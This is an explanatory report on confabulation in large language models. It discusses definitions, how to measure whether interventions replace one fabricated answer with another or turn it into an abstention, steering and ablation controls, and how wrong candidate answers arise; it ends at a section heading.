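# Confabulation in large language models: replacing one fabricated answer with another versus turning it into an abstention

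## What confabulation is and what a model could do instead

Confabulation is when a large language model gives a specific, confident and wrong answer to a question whose answer it does not have. Large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, are programs trained on a very large body of writing. They answer a question by generating, piece by piece, words that plausibly follow it, and plausible words can be false. A model can also respond with "I don't know" instead of an answer, and models sometimes do.

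Take the question of who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The answer is Rod Steiger. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, uses this question as a typical obscure item in a test set, and Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, confidently names the wrong actor. A model without the fact could reply in several ways. It could name Steiger by a lucky guess. It could name Paul Newman, which would be a fabrication, or Spencer Tracy, which would be a different fabrication. Or it could reply that it does not know who won, which is an abstention. (Newman and Tracy are illustrations here, not recorded output.)

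Suppose a model fabricates the answer "Paul Newman", and a developer tries to correct it by training the model further, rewriting its instructions or altering its internal values while it runs. If the model then answers "Spencer Tracy", which is also fabricated, the change is a *replacement*. If it says that it does not know, the change is a *conversion* from fabrication to abstention. The model might also give the correct name, most obviously when it had the fact all along but had failed to retrieve it.

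Replacing one fabricated answer with another does not help the person who asked. Someone who reads "Spencer Tracy" is as wrong about 1968 as someone who reads "Paul Newman", and just as unlikely to look it up, because, as *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) points out, a confident wrong answer gives the reader no cue to check. After an abstention, the person still has no answer but knows they need one. Developers can also be misled, because a test that checks only whether the original error is gone will count both a new fabrication and an abstention as successes.

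*Where Confabulation Lives* (Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, 2025) includes an example of both kinds of reply. The researchers asked Llama 3, an open model from Meta, for the early signs of "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", a condition that does not exist. The unaltered model listed headaches, facial pain and numbness in the limbs. When the researchers pushed the model's internal state one way, it replied that there was no such disorder and that it had no information on it. When they pushed the opposite way, it fabricated a different set of symptoms, including a gradual loss of movement, perception and mental ability. The second push, which was meant to encourage fabrication, shows that the content of a fabrication can change completely while the model goes on fabricating.

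### Where the word comes from

The term "confabulation" comes from neurology and psychiatry. Its root is the Latin *fabula*, "story" (Bortolotti, 2017, *Stranger than Fiction*). The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described patients who made false statements about the past that they believed were correct, which he called "pseudo-reminiscences". The word "confabulation" came into use later, with Bonhoeffer, Wernicke, Pick and Kraepelin, according to Lorente-Rovira, Berrios and colleagues (2011, *Confabulations (I)*).

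Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, describes a 61-year-old man with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder. His doctors asked him a set of questions, some of which should be answered "I don't know". He told them that Marilyn Monroe's father had been a chauffeur. He also said that he had worked as an aircraft technician the previous year, when he had actually done that job thirty years earlier. He fits well with Coltheart and Turner's definition of confabulation, quoted by Bortolotti, in which a person who doesn't know the answer to a question gives one anyway instead of saying "I don't know", with no intention to deceive.

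In people, a missing memory is not enough to produce confabulation. Lorente-Rovira and colleagues report that in patients with Korsakoff's syndrome the confabulations tend to fade even when the severe amnesia persists, and that healthy people do not usually confabulate when their memory fails. This suggests that a language model might also be able to lack an answer without inventing one, but the analogy cannot settle the question. One way to find out is to test whether a model's fabricated answers give way to other fabrications (replacement) or to abstentions (conversion).

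The more common word for a model's false output is "hallucination". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object to it because in psychiatry a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, and a language model has no sensory experiences. They define confabulation as a mistaken reconstruction, shaped by existing knowledge and context, that the speaker does not recognise as wrong. They think this describes text generated from learned patterns much better, though they concede that the word is less familiar and less evocative. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, also argues that "hallucination" wrongly places the error in perception.

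"Confabulation" also has faults. Smith and colleagues say they do not mean to attribute human traits to models, yet they define the word as a false memory "not intended to deceive", which is informative only about something that could intend to deceive. *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts*, a 2026 paper, objects that the term presumes agency and an epistemic stance, meaning an attitude towards the truth of what one asserts. Bortolotti's confabulators sincerely believe their stories, but a fabricated reply is not evidence that a model has a comparable belief. The word also suggests damage, because clinical confabulation is a symptom of disease or injury, whereas a model that fabricates may be running as its developers left it. "Fabrication" avoids the medical overtones, and Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which about 40 per cent of researchers preferred it, though it faintly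 suggests deceit. The two words can be used as synonyms as long as neither is taken to imply belief, intention or illness.

### Competing definitions

Researchers who have settled on the word still use it for different things.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserve the word "confabulation" for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that starts off the program's random choices between words). Kim and colleagues apply it to questions that the model answers wrongly and without expressing uncertainty under every rephrasing, instruction and sampling setting tried. Ardoin and colleagues use it to mean inventing facts about unknown entities, such as a made-up disease or a pianist who never lived.

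Farquhar and colleagues' definition depends on whether the answer varies, and Kim and colleagues' depends on whether the error persists. The two are compatible, since a question meets both if every answer is wrong in a new way and no rephrasing brings out the truth or an admission of ignorance. When Farquhar and colleagues repeatedly asked a model for the function of STARD10, a protein that transfers lipids, one answer said it regulates the cell's internal skeleton and another said it regulates the recombination of genes. This shows that one wrong answer can replace another even when nobody has changed the model.

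The two definitions give different results in other cases. Farquhar and colleagues' opening example of confabulation is a model that sometimes names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib correctly and sometimes does not. Kim and colleagues would not count this as confabulation, because a correct answer under any condition shows that the model can retrieve the fact. They call such an error a "semantic illusion", after the people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah. Conversely, Kim and colleagues would count a model that repeats a popular misconception however the question is phrased, but Farquhar and colleagues would not, because they exclude consistent errors learned from faulty training data.

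Kim and colleagues also give their definition formally, and the form has a consequence for conversion. Let c stand for any one of the conditions under which they put the question (the original wording included), and r(c) for the model's reply under that condition. The question is a confabulation if

for all c: correct(r(c)) = 0 and unc(r(c)) = 0,

where correct(r(c)) is 1 for a right answer and unc(r(c)) is 1 for an expression of uncertainty. A single "I don't know" under a single condition therefore moves a never-correct question out of the class and into a separate one for expressed uncertainty. One of their instruction schemes includes an explicit invitation to say "I don't know". So a fabrication that such an instruction converts into an abstention was, by this definition, not a confabulation in the first place. The labels also depend on how many conditions the researchers try, and Kim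 and colleagues accordingly treat their count of confabulations as an upper bound on the knowledge that the model cannot reach.

Ardoin and colleagues define confabulation differently. Their definition excludes the Steiger question because the Academy Awards are real and well known. A question about an invented disease has no correct answer to recover, so the only good outcome is for the model to abstain or point out that the disease does not exist. This makes the experiments clean, but it is unclear how far the results apply to obscure facts about real things.

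In this report, a *fabrication*, or confabulation, is a specific, confidently stated wrong answer to a question whose answer the model does not have or does not retrieve. An *abstention* is a reply that declines to answer because the model does not know. Several papers call this "refusal", a word better kept for declining for safety reasons, as when a model will not explain how to make a weapon. We define fabrication for individual replies, without assuming what they can turn into, so that we can follow what happens to an answer when somebody changes the model. The definition is hard to apply because, as Kim and colleagues admit, nobody can verify from the outside whether a model possesses a piece of knowledge. Experimenters get round this by asking about invented things, very obscure facts, or events later than the model's training data.

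### How a model produces a reply, and how researchers read and change it

A model first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and adjusts that vector based on the other tokens. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, describe this step as contextualising the vector. It happens in a stack of *layers*, each of which revises the vectors from the layer below and passes them on. The vector at one layer and one token position is a *hidden state*. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, and each hidden state contains 2,048 numbers.

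After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the last token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, about 152,000 of them in Qwen3-1.7B. This is the *next-token probability*. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. It may always pick the most probable token, so that the same question always gets the same reply, or draw at random according to the probabilities, so that the reply depends on the random seed. The first words of a reply constrain the rest. A reply that begins with an *opener* such as "As of my knowledge cutoff" often becomes an abstention, though it can still end in a name.

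Since a hidden state in Qwen3-1.7B is a list of 2,048 numbers, one can treat it as a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions. A *direction* is a fixed vector in that space that goes with some property or behaviour. The simplest way to find one is to collect hidden states from two groups of questions, say about real diseases and about invented ones, average each group and subtract:

v = mean(h, invented) − mean(h, real),

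where h is a hidden state. Ardoin and colleagues use a refinement of this method in which many of the entries of v are zero.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off a model's hidden states. To build one that distinguishes fabrications from abstentions, they record the hidden state at the last token of each question, before the model generates anything, and note whether the reply is a fabrication or an abstention. They then fit a weighted sum of the hidden state's values to be positive for one group and negative for the other, and test it on questions not used in the fitting. If most abstentions follow questions that mention a recent year, a high-scoring probe may only be detecting the year, so Kazei compares each probe with classifiers that are given only the question.

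The other tools change the model's computation. *Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden state while the model runs:

h ← h + αv,

where the number α sets the strength of the push and its sign sets which way it goes. Ardoin and colleagues did this at layer 14 of Llama 3 to get the two altered replies about the invented disorder. *Ablation* removes something while the model runs. For a direction, this means subtracting whatever part of the hidden state lies along it:

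h ← h − (h·u)u,

where u is the direction scaled to length one and h·u measures how far h extends along it. Researchers can also ablate a single neuron (one of the small computing units inside a layer) by setting its contribution to zero.

A *sparse autoencoder feature* is a finer unit to work with. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of directions from a large dictionary, using only a few at a time. Each direction in the dictionary is a feature. Some features have a recognisable meaning. For example, one might be active when a reply is about to open with an apology. Researchers can read a feature as they would a probe, steer with it, or ablate it.

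All of these methods need access to the numbers inside the model, which is a large part of why most of the evidence comes from small open models. The main models Kazei studied have between 1.7 and 3 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), and the Llama 3 model that Ardoin and colleagues studied has 8 billion.

A probe shows what a researcher can read from a hidden state. Suppose a probe predicts, before the first word, that the model is about to fabricate a winner for 1968. The layers above may make no use of that information, and Kazei notes that whether the model uses the direction that a probe finds "is a separate question". Steering and ablation can test this, because they show whether changing the hidden state changes the reply. However, even if a strong enough intervention turns "Paul Newman" into "I don't know", the unaltered model may reach its abstentions by some other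 route.

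## Telling a replaced fabrication from an abstention

Telling whether a change to a model replaces its fabrications with new ones or turns them into abstentions requires counting the two separately, which the usual measures don't do. Accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly, groups fabrications and abstentions together. The three small models that Kazei compared have nearly the same accuracy, between 30 and 32 per cent. But when Llama 3.2 3B failed to give the correct answer to a question about events after its training data, it abstained in 475 of 487 cases. Qwen3-1.7B abstained in only about a third of such cases and fabricated in the rest.

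*The Character of Confabulation*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, starts from the same problem: a model that abstains on two-thirds of questions and a model that fabricates on two-thirds can have equal accuracy. The paper takes its categories from a 1987 study by Kopelman, who distinguished spontaneous confabulation (confident, elaborate and coherent) from provoked confabulation (briefer wrong answers to direct questions). Three measures stand in for the clinical signs:

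- Token-level entropy stands in for confident delivery. It is low when the model puts nearly all the probability on one next token.
- An elaboration ratio stands in for the amount of story around the answer.
- The gap between the confidence that the model reports and its actual confidence stands in for a failure to monitor itself.

The test covered 200 replies to trivia questions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. With reasoning off, the model abstained 69 per cent of the time. With reasoning on, it attempted every question and fabricated 66 per cent of its answers, 29 per cent spontaneous and 37 per cent provoked. Accuracy rose from 3 to 17 per cent, so these two conditions are not a pair with equal accuracy. The automatic sorting agreed with 50 hand-made labels at κ = 0.71 (κ is agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is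 chance level and 1 is perfect), which is respectable, but 50 labels is a small sample. Entropy is also not enough without the other measures, because Kazei found that the abstentions of Qwen3-1.7B are fluent, high-probability text too.

Grading each response as correct, wrong or abstained distinguishes a model that abstains from one that fabricates, but it doesn't show whether one fabrication has replaced another. If a model gives 100 wrong answers both before and after a change, the wrong answers could all be unchanged or all be new. The total would also stay at 100 if 20 fabrications became abstentions and 20 correct answers became fabrications.

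### The transition table

A transition table records what the answer to each question became. A fabrication can stay the same or become a different fabrication, an abstention or a correct answer. The invented example below applies each of two methods to the same 100 fabrications. It assumes that the program always picks the most probable token, so the unaltered model would repeat all 100.

| 100 fabrications (invented) | Same fabrication | Different fabrication | Abstention | Correct |
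|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 10 | 80 | 8 | 2 |
| Method B | 40 | 5 | 50 | 5 |

Method A changes 90 fabricated answers and method B changes 60. A developer who checks only whether the original errors are gone will prefer A. But 80 of A's changes replace one fabrication with another, so A removes only 10 fabrications, while B removes 55.

A three-way grade would get those two totals right, with 90 wrong answers left under A and 45 under B, but it would not distinguish A from a method that does almost nothing. Suppose a third method left 90 fabrications word for word as they were and produced 8 abstentions and 2 correct answers. Its grades would be identical to A's. Yet A evidently affected something that influences which name the model gives, without much effect on whether it gives a name at all, while the third method may have affected neither.

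The nearest precedent comes from Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, who trained Llama 2 chat models to say "I don't know" when they would otherwise be wrong. They graded each question before and after training, which gives nine cells, and built scores from them. Their prudence score is

prudence = [N(wrong→abstain) + N(abstain→abstain)] / [N(wrong→wrong) + N(wrong→abstain) + N(abstain→wrong) + N(abstain→abstain)],

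where N counts the questions that made each move. On the invented fabrications, A scores 8/98, or about 8 per cent, and B scores 50/95, or about 53 per cent. The score rewards conversion, as it should. But wrong→wrong is a single cell, so the method that left 90 fabrications untouched scores the same 8 per cent as A.

More detailed tables exist in related fields. *Which Differences Matter?* (2026) tested models that answer with the help of a supplied table, which was correct in one run and manipulated in the other. Its transition matrices separate answers that stay correct, answers that follow the manipulated table and answers that switch to some other wrong option. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) gives paired counts for models tested on 900 image-question pairs. It distinguishes three types of refusal but puts all answers in one class, so its counts don't show when one wrong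 answer replaces another.

### The other half of the table

So far the example includes only questions that the model got wrong. A method that made the model reply "I don't know" to everything would convert all 100 fabrications. To expose this, the table needs a second half for questions that the model originally answered correctly. Suppose there are 100 of those too, again invented:

| 100 correct answers (invented) | Still correct | Fabrication | Abstention |
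|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 97 | 2 | 1 |
| Method B | 70 | 5 | 25 |

However, B makes the model abstain on a quarter of the questions it could answer, which is over-abstention. Yang and colleagues measure this with an over-conservativeness score, the share of originally correct answers that turn into abstentions. A scores 1 per cent and B 25 per cent. They then average prudence with one minus over-conservativeness to get an honesty score, which is about 0.54 for A and 0.64 for B.

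The two methods rank the other way round on accuracy, which starts at 50 per cent and falls to 49.5 under A and to 37.5 under B, because abstentions don't count as correct. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a survey of 116 works, proposes splitting such a change into a repair rate (the share of initially wrong answers that become correct) and a harm rate (the share of initially correct answers that stop being correct). Method B has a repair rate of 5 per cent and a harm rate of 30 per cent. Neither rate captures B's main effect, which is to turn fabrications into abstentions. Whether that effect justifies losing 25 correct answers depends on how badly a wrong answer would affect the person who asked.

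The denominator also matters. B's 25 over-abstentions are 25 per cent of the correct answers but 12.5 per cent of the 200 questions, so reporting only the second figure makes the damage look half as large. *Which Differences Matter?* reports its main transition both as a share of all the questions concerned and as a share of those the model first answered correctly, along with the raw counts.

### Comparing methods that answer different numbers of questions

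Method B leaves 50 wrong answers among 200 questions (45 old fabrications or replacements and 5 new ones), where the unaltered model gave 100. Some of that improvement comes simply from answering less. Huang separates the two effects with three quantities. Coverage, C, is the probability that the model answers. Selective risk, R_sel, is the probability that an answer is wrong, given that the model answers. Joint risk, R_joint, is the probability that the model answers and is wrong. They are related by

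R_joint = C × R_sel.

The unaltered model in the example answers every question and is wrong half the time, so its joint risk is 0.5. Under method B, the model answers 125 of the 200 questions (a coverage of 0.625) and gets 50 of them wrong (a selective risk of 0.4), so its joint risk is 0.25.

A program that withholds 37.5 per cent of the model's replies at random has the same coverage as B, 0.625. Its selective risk stays at 0.5, and its joint risk falls to about 0.31. Random withholding therefore achieves three-quarters of B's improvement in joint risk. Unlike random withholding, B also lowers selective risk, from 0.5 to 0.4, because it withholds wrong answers somewhat more often than right ones.

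Huang therefore recommends comparing methods at matched coverage where the task permits. With steering, a researcher can adjust the strength of each method until both answer the same share of questions, then compare their errors. The same problem arises when a method makes a model answer more often. Huang cites DoLa, which chooses words by contrasting the predictions of late and early layers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, DoLa raised the share of replies that were both true and informative from 31.7 to 49.1 per cent. This gain came from the model committing to an answer more often, as the share of informative replies rose from 69.0 to 92.4 per cent while the share of true replies fell from 62.5 to 56.4 per cent.

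### Openers that do not lead to abstentions

The abstention column is the easiest to inflate. Reading thousands of replies is slow, so researchers often search for set phrases such as openers. Kazei pushed the hidden state of Qwen3-1.7B towards abstention on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. At one strength, 97 per cent of the replies began with an opener, but only 30 per cent were abstentions when graded as a whole. The others went on to give an answer. Counting openers would have given a conversion rate more than three times the true one.

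The phrase list that Yang and colleagues use has a related weakness. They classify any reply containing a phrase such as "I'm not familiar with" as an "I don't know" reply. They noticed that a model occasionally uses such a phrase and then gives the right answer, and they count those replies as "loosely correct" when they compute accuracy. They make no similar correction for a reply that contains an apology and then names Paul Newman, so it would be counted as an abstention although it contains a fabrication.

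Length limits can cause the same mistake. Kazei's replies stop at 64 tokens, so a reply that opens with a disclaimer may end before it gives a fabricated name and look like an abstention. Answer-extraction software can also fail, as it did in a study of "hallucination neurons" discussed in a later section.

### Judges that mistake detail for error

In larger experiments, researchers usually have another language model, called a judge, grade the answers. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, checked seven such judges against human labels. Each of three open models answered the same 300 questions, and one person labelled all 900 answers. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers, and the two agreed on 90.3 per cent of those.

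The judges' performance depended heavily on their instructions. One instruction told the judge to flag any claim that the reference answer did not support. Reference answers in these question sets are short, often just a name, so a correct answer with a true detail added counts as "unsupported". Under this instruction, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 Mistral-7B answers that the human had passed. When told to flag only contradictions and specific false details, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 40 but missed 17 real errors. This clearer instruction did not help every judge, and Llama-3-8B missed 117 of Mistral's 153 false answers when using it.

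To test whether the extra detail caused the false flags, Valjakka and colleagues removed it. They had GPT-5.6 Sol shorten 140 answers that both humans had labelled as free of fabrication, keeping only the core of each answer and changing nothing except by deleting words. Human auditors then compared the short and long versions without seeing the judge's labels and threw out two failed extractions. In the remaining 138, average length fell from 48.4 words to 15.6. GPT-5-mini judged both versions under the stricter, reference-only instruction. It wrongly flagged 73 of the long answers (52.9 per cent) and 32 of the short ones (23.2 per cent). After shortening, 45 answers changed from wrongly flagged to correctly passed and 4 changed from passed to flagged, while 28 were flagged both times and 61 passed both times.

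Only the words around the answers had changed. A steering method that just makes a model terser could therefore appear, to a judge of this kind, to have removed many fabrications. Elaboration was not the only problem, since 28 answers stayed flagged. Long answers are harder for judges even under the better instruction. The three judges that agreed best with the humans disagreed with the main annotator on 4 to 5 per cent of answers of up to 32 tokens, and on 18 to 19 per cent of complete answers of 96 tokens or more.

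Valjakka and colleagues label an answer such as "I am not sure" as not hallucinated, the same label they give a correct answer. That suits their purpose of checking detectors of false claims, but in a transition table it would merge abstentions with recovered facts. Mistakes in the reference answers affect the abstention column less because, as Kazei points out, a wrong reference can switch a reply between correct and wrong but cannot change whether it counts as an abstention.

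### When two wrong answers are the same

Separating replacements from unchanged fabrications requires deciding whether two wrong answers are the same, and comparing their wording is an unreliable way to do this. "The Academy Award for Best Actor went to Paul Newman" and "The Academy Award for Best Actor went to Spencer Tracy" are different answers, though only the name changes. "It was Newman" gives the same answer as the first sentence but shares only one word with it. Valjakka and colleagues found that ROUGE-L, a standard measure of word overlap, agreed only weakly with human labels even on the simpler task of comparing answers with a reference (κ between 0.35 and 0.47, with the threshold tuned on separate questions).

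A better rule is to match by meaning, counting two answers as the same if, given the question, each implies the other. Farquhar and colleagues group repeated answers this way to measure how much a model's answers vary. However, "Paul Newman, for *Cool Hand Luke*" implies "Paul Newman" but not the other way around, so the rule, applied strictly, would count a replacement when the model has only added a film. Cutting each reply down to what the question asked for before comparing would avoid this. The deletion-only extraction that Valjakka and colleagues used would work, since it cannot introduce a new name.

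Some fabrications have no single central claim to compare. Llama 3's two lists of symptoms for an invented disorder could have shared one symptom out of three, and a researcher would have to decide in advance how much overlap makes them the same fabrication. Vague replies are also hard to classify. If "Paul Newman" becomes "a well-known American actor", the model has neither abstained nor offered a new fabrication, so counting the reply as either would be inaccurate.

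### Changes that would have happened anyway

Random draws alone can replace one fabrication with another, as in the STARD10 example, and the size of this effect is easy to work out. If the model gives wrong answer i with probability pᵢ, two independent replies differ with probability

1 − Σ pᵢ².

Suppose a model asked about 1968 names Paul Newman 50 per cent of the time, Spencer Tracy 30 per cent and a third wrong actor 20 per cent. Two replies differ with probability 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62. Asked 100 such questions twice, the unaltered model would replace about 62 of its own fabrications, which would make method A's 80 replacements much less impressive.

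The remedy is to run the unaltered model twice and draw up a transition table between the two runs. This also corrects a bias that comes from choosing questions by their first reply. If a model gets a question right one time in three, it will sometimes get it wrong on the first run, and the question will be included in the set of fabrications. The model may well get it right on the next run, and without a rerun of the unaltered model, that correct answer would be wrongly attributed to the intervention. Kim and colleagues' "semantic illusions" pose the same problem when the intervention is a change of instructions, since a model can recover those answers after the question is simply reworded. The right comparison in that case is a rewording that includes no advice about abstaining.

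Always picking the most probable token removes random sampling, but a rerun is still worthwhile. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared a model's answers to school mathematics problems with a cache, a store of earlier computation, switched on and off. Much of the text changed, but accuracy showed no consistent net loss. The paper recommends recording changes in wording separately from changes in grade. A change in a wrong answer's wording is only a reason to look closer, because the new text may contain the old fabrication.

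### Random interventions of equal size

A rerun shows how much the answers move when nobody touches the model. Steering can also move them simply because it disturbs the hidden state, whatever the direction of the push. Huang therefore lists interventions of the same magnitude in random directions among the useful controls. The researcher draws a random vector r, scales it to the length of the steering vector αv,

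r ← ‖αv‖ · r / ‖r‖,

and adds it at the same layer and token position. In the 2,048-dimensional space of Qwen3-1.7B, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given one, so r contains next to nothing of v. For ablation, the natural equivalent is to remove a random direction, or the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

Kazei ran this control on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Pushing the hidden state by about a third of its typical length along the model's abstention direction turned 30 per cent of wrong answers into abstentions, compared with 3 to 7 per cent for two random directions. At about nine-tenths of the typical length, the abstention direction converted 40 per cent and the random directions up to 20 per cent. The abstention direction therefore has an effect beyond that of an arbitrary push, but its advantage is clearer with the smaller push. In Qwen3-1.7B,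 one random direction disrupted some of the model's abstentions once the push was longer than the hidden state. A very strong push can therefore change replies by its size alone, and one or two random directions are too few to show how often that happens.

Reports of such controls usually give only the abstention rate, but the whole transition table would be more useful. A random push might produce almost no abstentions and still replace many fabricated names with others, because a model without the fact may give several wrong names similar probabilities, and a small disturbance can change which one ranks first. If random pushes replaced 75 of the 100 fabrications in the invented example, method A's 80 replacements would be no evidence that its direction is related to fabrication.

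## Where the content of a fabricated answer comes from

A small disturbance can swap one wrong name for another only if the second was already almost as likely as the first. One way to check for such alternatives is to repeat the question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. They told it to give the day and month if it knew. On three attempts in May 2025, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

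All three answers are dates, as the question required, and none is more plausible than the others. A guess is very unlikely to be right, since only one of 365 possible birthdays is correct for each person.

The paper's other example is the title of Kalai's dissertation. GPT-4o gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" (2002), DeepSeek's R1 gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" (2005), and Llama 4 Scout gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" (2007). No model got the title or the year right. But all three titles are plausible for a researcher in machine-learning theory, so the models probably generated them from an association between Kalai's name and his field.

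Both examples fit a simple account of recall. The question first fixes the type of answer, such as a date or, for the 1968 Academy Award, an actor. Other words in the question then favour the candidates of that type they often appeared with in the training text, so "1968" favours film stars of the 1960s over those of the 1990s. If the model has learned the fact, it favours one candidate far more than the rest. If it hasn't, the type and the associations still narrow the choice, but they leave several plausible candidates that the model favours about equally.

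A network does not necessarily do this in separate stages. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) summarises earlier research that found models store factual associations largely in their feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own. Attention, which passes information between tokens, then moves the retrieved attribute to the place where the answer begins. Why a model without the fact picks one of these candidates instead of abstaining is a separate question. The explanation involves both the model's recognition of the person or thing being asked about and, as Kalai and colleagues argue, training that rewards guessing.

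### Deleting one candidate promotes the next

The candidate account predicts that removing one fabricated answer will usually produce another. Suppose a model's possible replies to the 1968 question have these probabilities. The numbers are invented, and each reply counts as a single choice for now.

| Reply (invented) | Original | Newman deleted | Abstention raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Newman | 0.400 | – | 0.211 |
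| Spencer Tracy | 0.250 | 0.417 | 0.132 |
| A third wrong actor | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.105 |
| A fourth wrong actor | 0.100 | 0.167 | 0.053 |
| Abstention | 0.050 | 0.083 | 0.500 |

Deleting Newman leaves a total probability of 0.60, so we divide each remaining probability by 0.60 to make the total 1 again, which keeps the replies in the same order. Tracy becomes the most probable reply at 0.417, while abstention rises only from 0.05 to 0.083. Deleting Tracy as well raises abstention to 0.143. Deleting the third actor raises it to 0.333, which is still below the fourth actor's 0.667, so abstention becomes the most probable reply only when all four names are deleted.

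The last column shows the alternative, which is to raise abstention directly. A model gives each option a score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities by

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where zᵢ is the logit of option i. Adding an amount a to the logit for abstention multiplies its odds by exp(a). The original odds are 0.05 to 0.95, or 1 to 19, so bringing abstention to one half requires

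a = ln 19 ≈ 2.94.

Deleting "Newman" leaves the odds of abstention at 1 to 11, so the logit must still rise by ln 11, about 2.40, to reach even odds. Deleting the model's most likely fabrication therefore provides less than a fifth of the total increase needed.

The calculation assumes that the other scores stay where they are. In a real network they may not, because the model computes all its logits from the same hidden state. Leaving out some details, the logit of token j is

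zⱼ = wⱼ·h,

where h is the last hidden state and wⱼ is a fixed vector for that token. Changing h by an amount δ therefore changes every logit, each by wⱼ·δ. If actors' names have similar vectors, a push that lowers Newman's score will lower Tracy's too. Lowering all four actors by 2.94 has the same effect as raising abstention by 2.94, so an intervention aimed at one name could in principle cause a conversion. It could also raise the score of a name that was previously out of the running.

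A real model also generates its reply token by token, which makes replacement more likely. If every reply that names an actor begins "The Academy Award for Best Actor went to", the replies naming the four actors contribute a combined probability of 0.95 to that opening, against 0.05 for the opening of an abstention. By the time the model reaches the name, it has already begun an answer instead of an abstention, so deleting "Newman" at that point leaves little except other actors.

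### How cues favour a wrong candidate

Experiments support the idea that a model is more likely to give a particular answer when the question contains words associated with it. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) opens with a question that asks a model which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, was associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with an act called the All-Stars. The answer is Stewart, because Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, but the model picks Clapton. A possible explanation is that the record label, which fits both men, is much more strongly associated with Clapton in the training text.

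They describe the competition with a formula. A *key* is an association that leads to one of the answers. If k_r leads to the right answer, k_w to the wrong one, and x is the question, then

P(right) / P(wrong) ∝ [π(k_r) / π(k_w)] × [P(x | k_r) / P(x | k_w)].

The first ratio compares how common the two associations were in training, and the second compares how well the question's wording fits each. Either ratio can favor a wrong answer. The formula assumes that each key reliably produces its answer, so it applies to facts the model has learned. It also assumes that an association's strength in the model follows its frequency in the training text.

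To test the effect of frequency, Tong and colleagues made up 50 pairs of people and trained three small models further on sentences about them, 40 for each person. One institution appeared in 2 sentences about one member of a pair and in up to 28 about the other. The test question came with short biographies of both people that each mentioned the institution, so it was useless as a clue. Mentioning it still moved the models towards the person it had appeared with more often. The shift, measured as a difference in log-probability per token, was close to zero when the institution had appeared equally often with both people. At the most uneven setting, it was 0.06 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.23 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.56 for Ministral 3 3B. The effect went the same way in all nine training runs.

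In another experiment, Tong and colleagues removed cues from real questions and recorded the answers Llama 3.1 8B gave. They used 91 questions from ScientistQA, a set of questions about scientists with two candidate answers each. The model had answered all 91 wrongly, although separate tests had shown that it had the facts it needed. In each question, one phrase favoured the right person and another favoured the wrong one. The researchers neutralised a phrase by replacing its input vectors with the model's average input vector, then sampled ten replies. As a control, they neutralised other phrases of the same length in similar positions.

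| Phrase neutralised | Right name (%) | Wrong name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9 | 60.9 |
| Cue for the wrong person | 52.4 | 44.7 |
| Control for that cue | 38.0 | 60.1 |
| Cue for the right person | 15.4 | 83.5 |
| Control for that cue | 32.5 | 65.9 |
| Both cues | 25.9 | 70.5 |
| Control for both | 27.7 | 70.4 |

Neutralising the misleading cue raised the share of correct answers by 14.5 percentage points, while its control had almost no effect. Neutralising the helpful cue lowered the share by 22.5 points, far more than its control did. Neutralising both was no better than neutralising random phrases. The effect therefore depends on which candidate a phrase supports rather than how much of the question is missing.

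In every row, the two names account for at least 96 per cent of the replies. Removing a cue moved probability from one name to the other and hardly ever to anything else, which is consistent with the arithmetic of deletion. But a question that asks for a choice between two people discourages abstention, so the experiment is a weak test of whether removing cues can produce it. The size of the effect also depends on the choice of questions, which had two strong, opposed cues.

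The answers improved because the right one was the runner-up. Tong and colleagues expect the shift to be less reliable when the model lacks the fact, and on the candidate account the next name would then usually be wrong too. A strong cue is not by itself a sign of error, because in a larger set of ScientistQA questions, neutralising a cue changed the model's preference about as much for correct answers as for wrong ones.

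### Errors that rephrasing corrects

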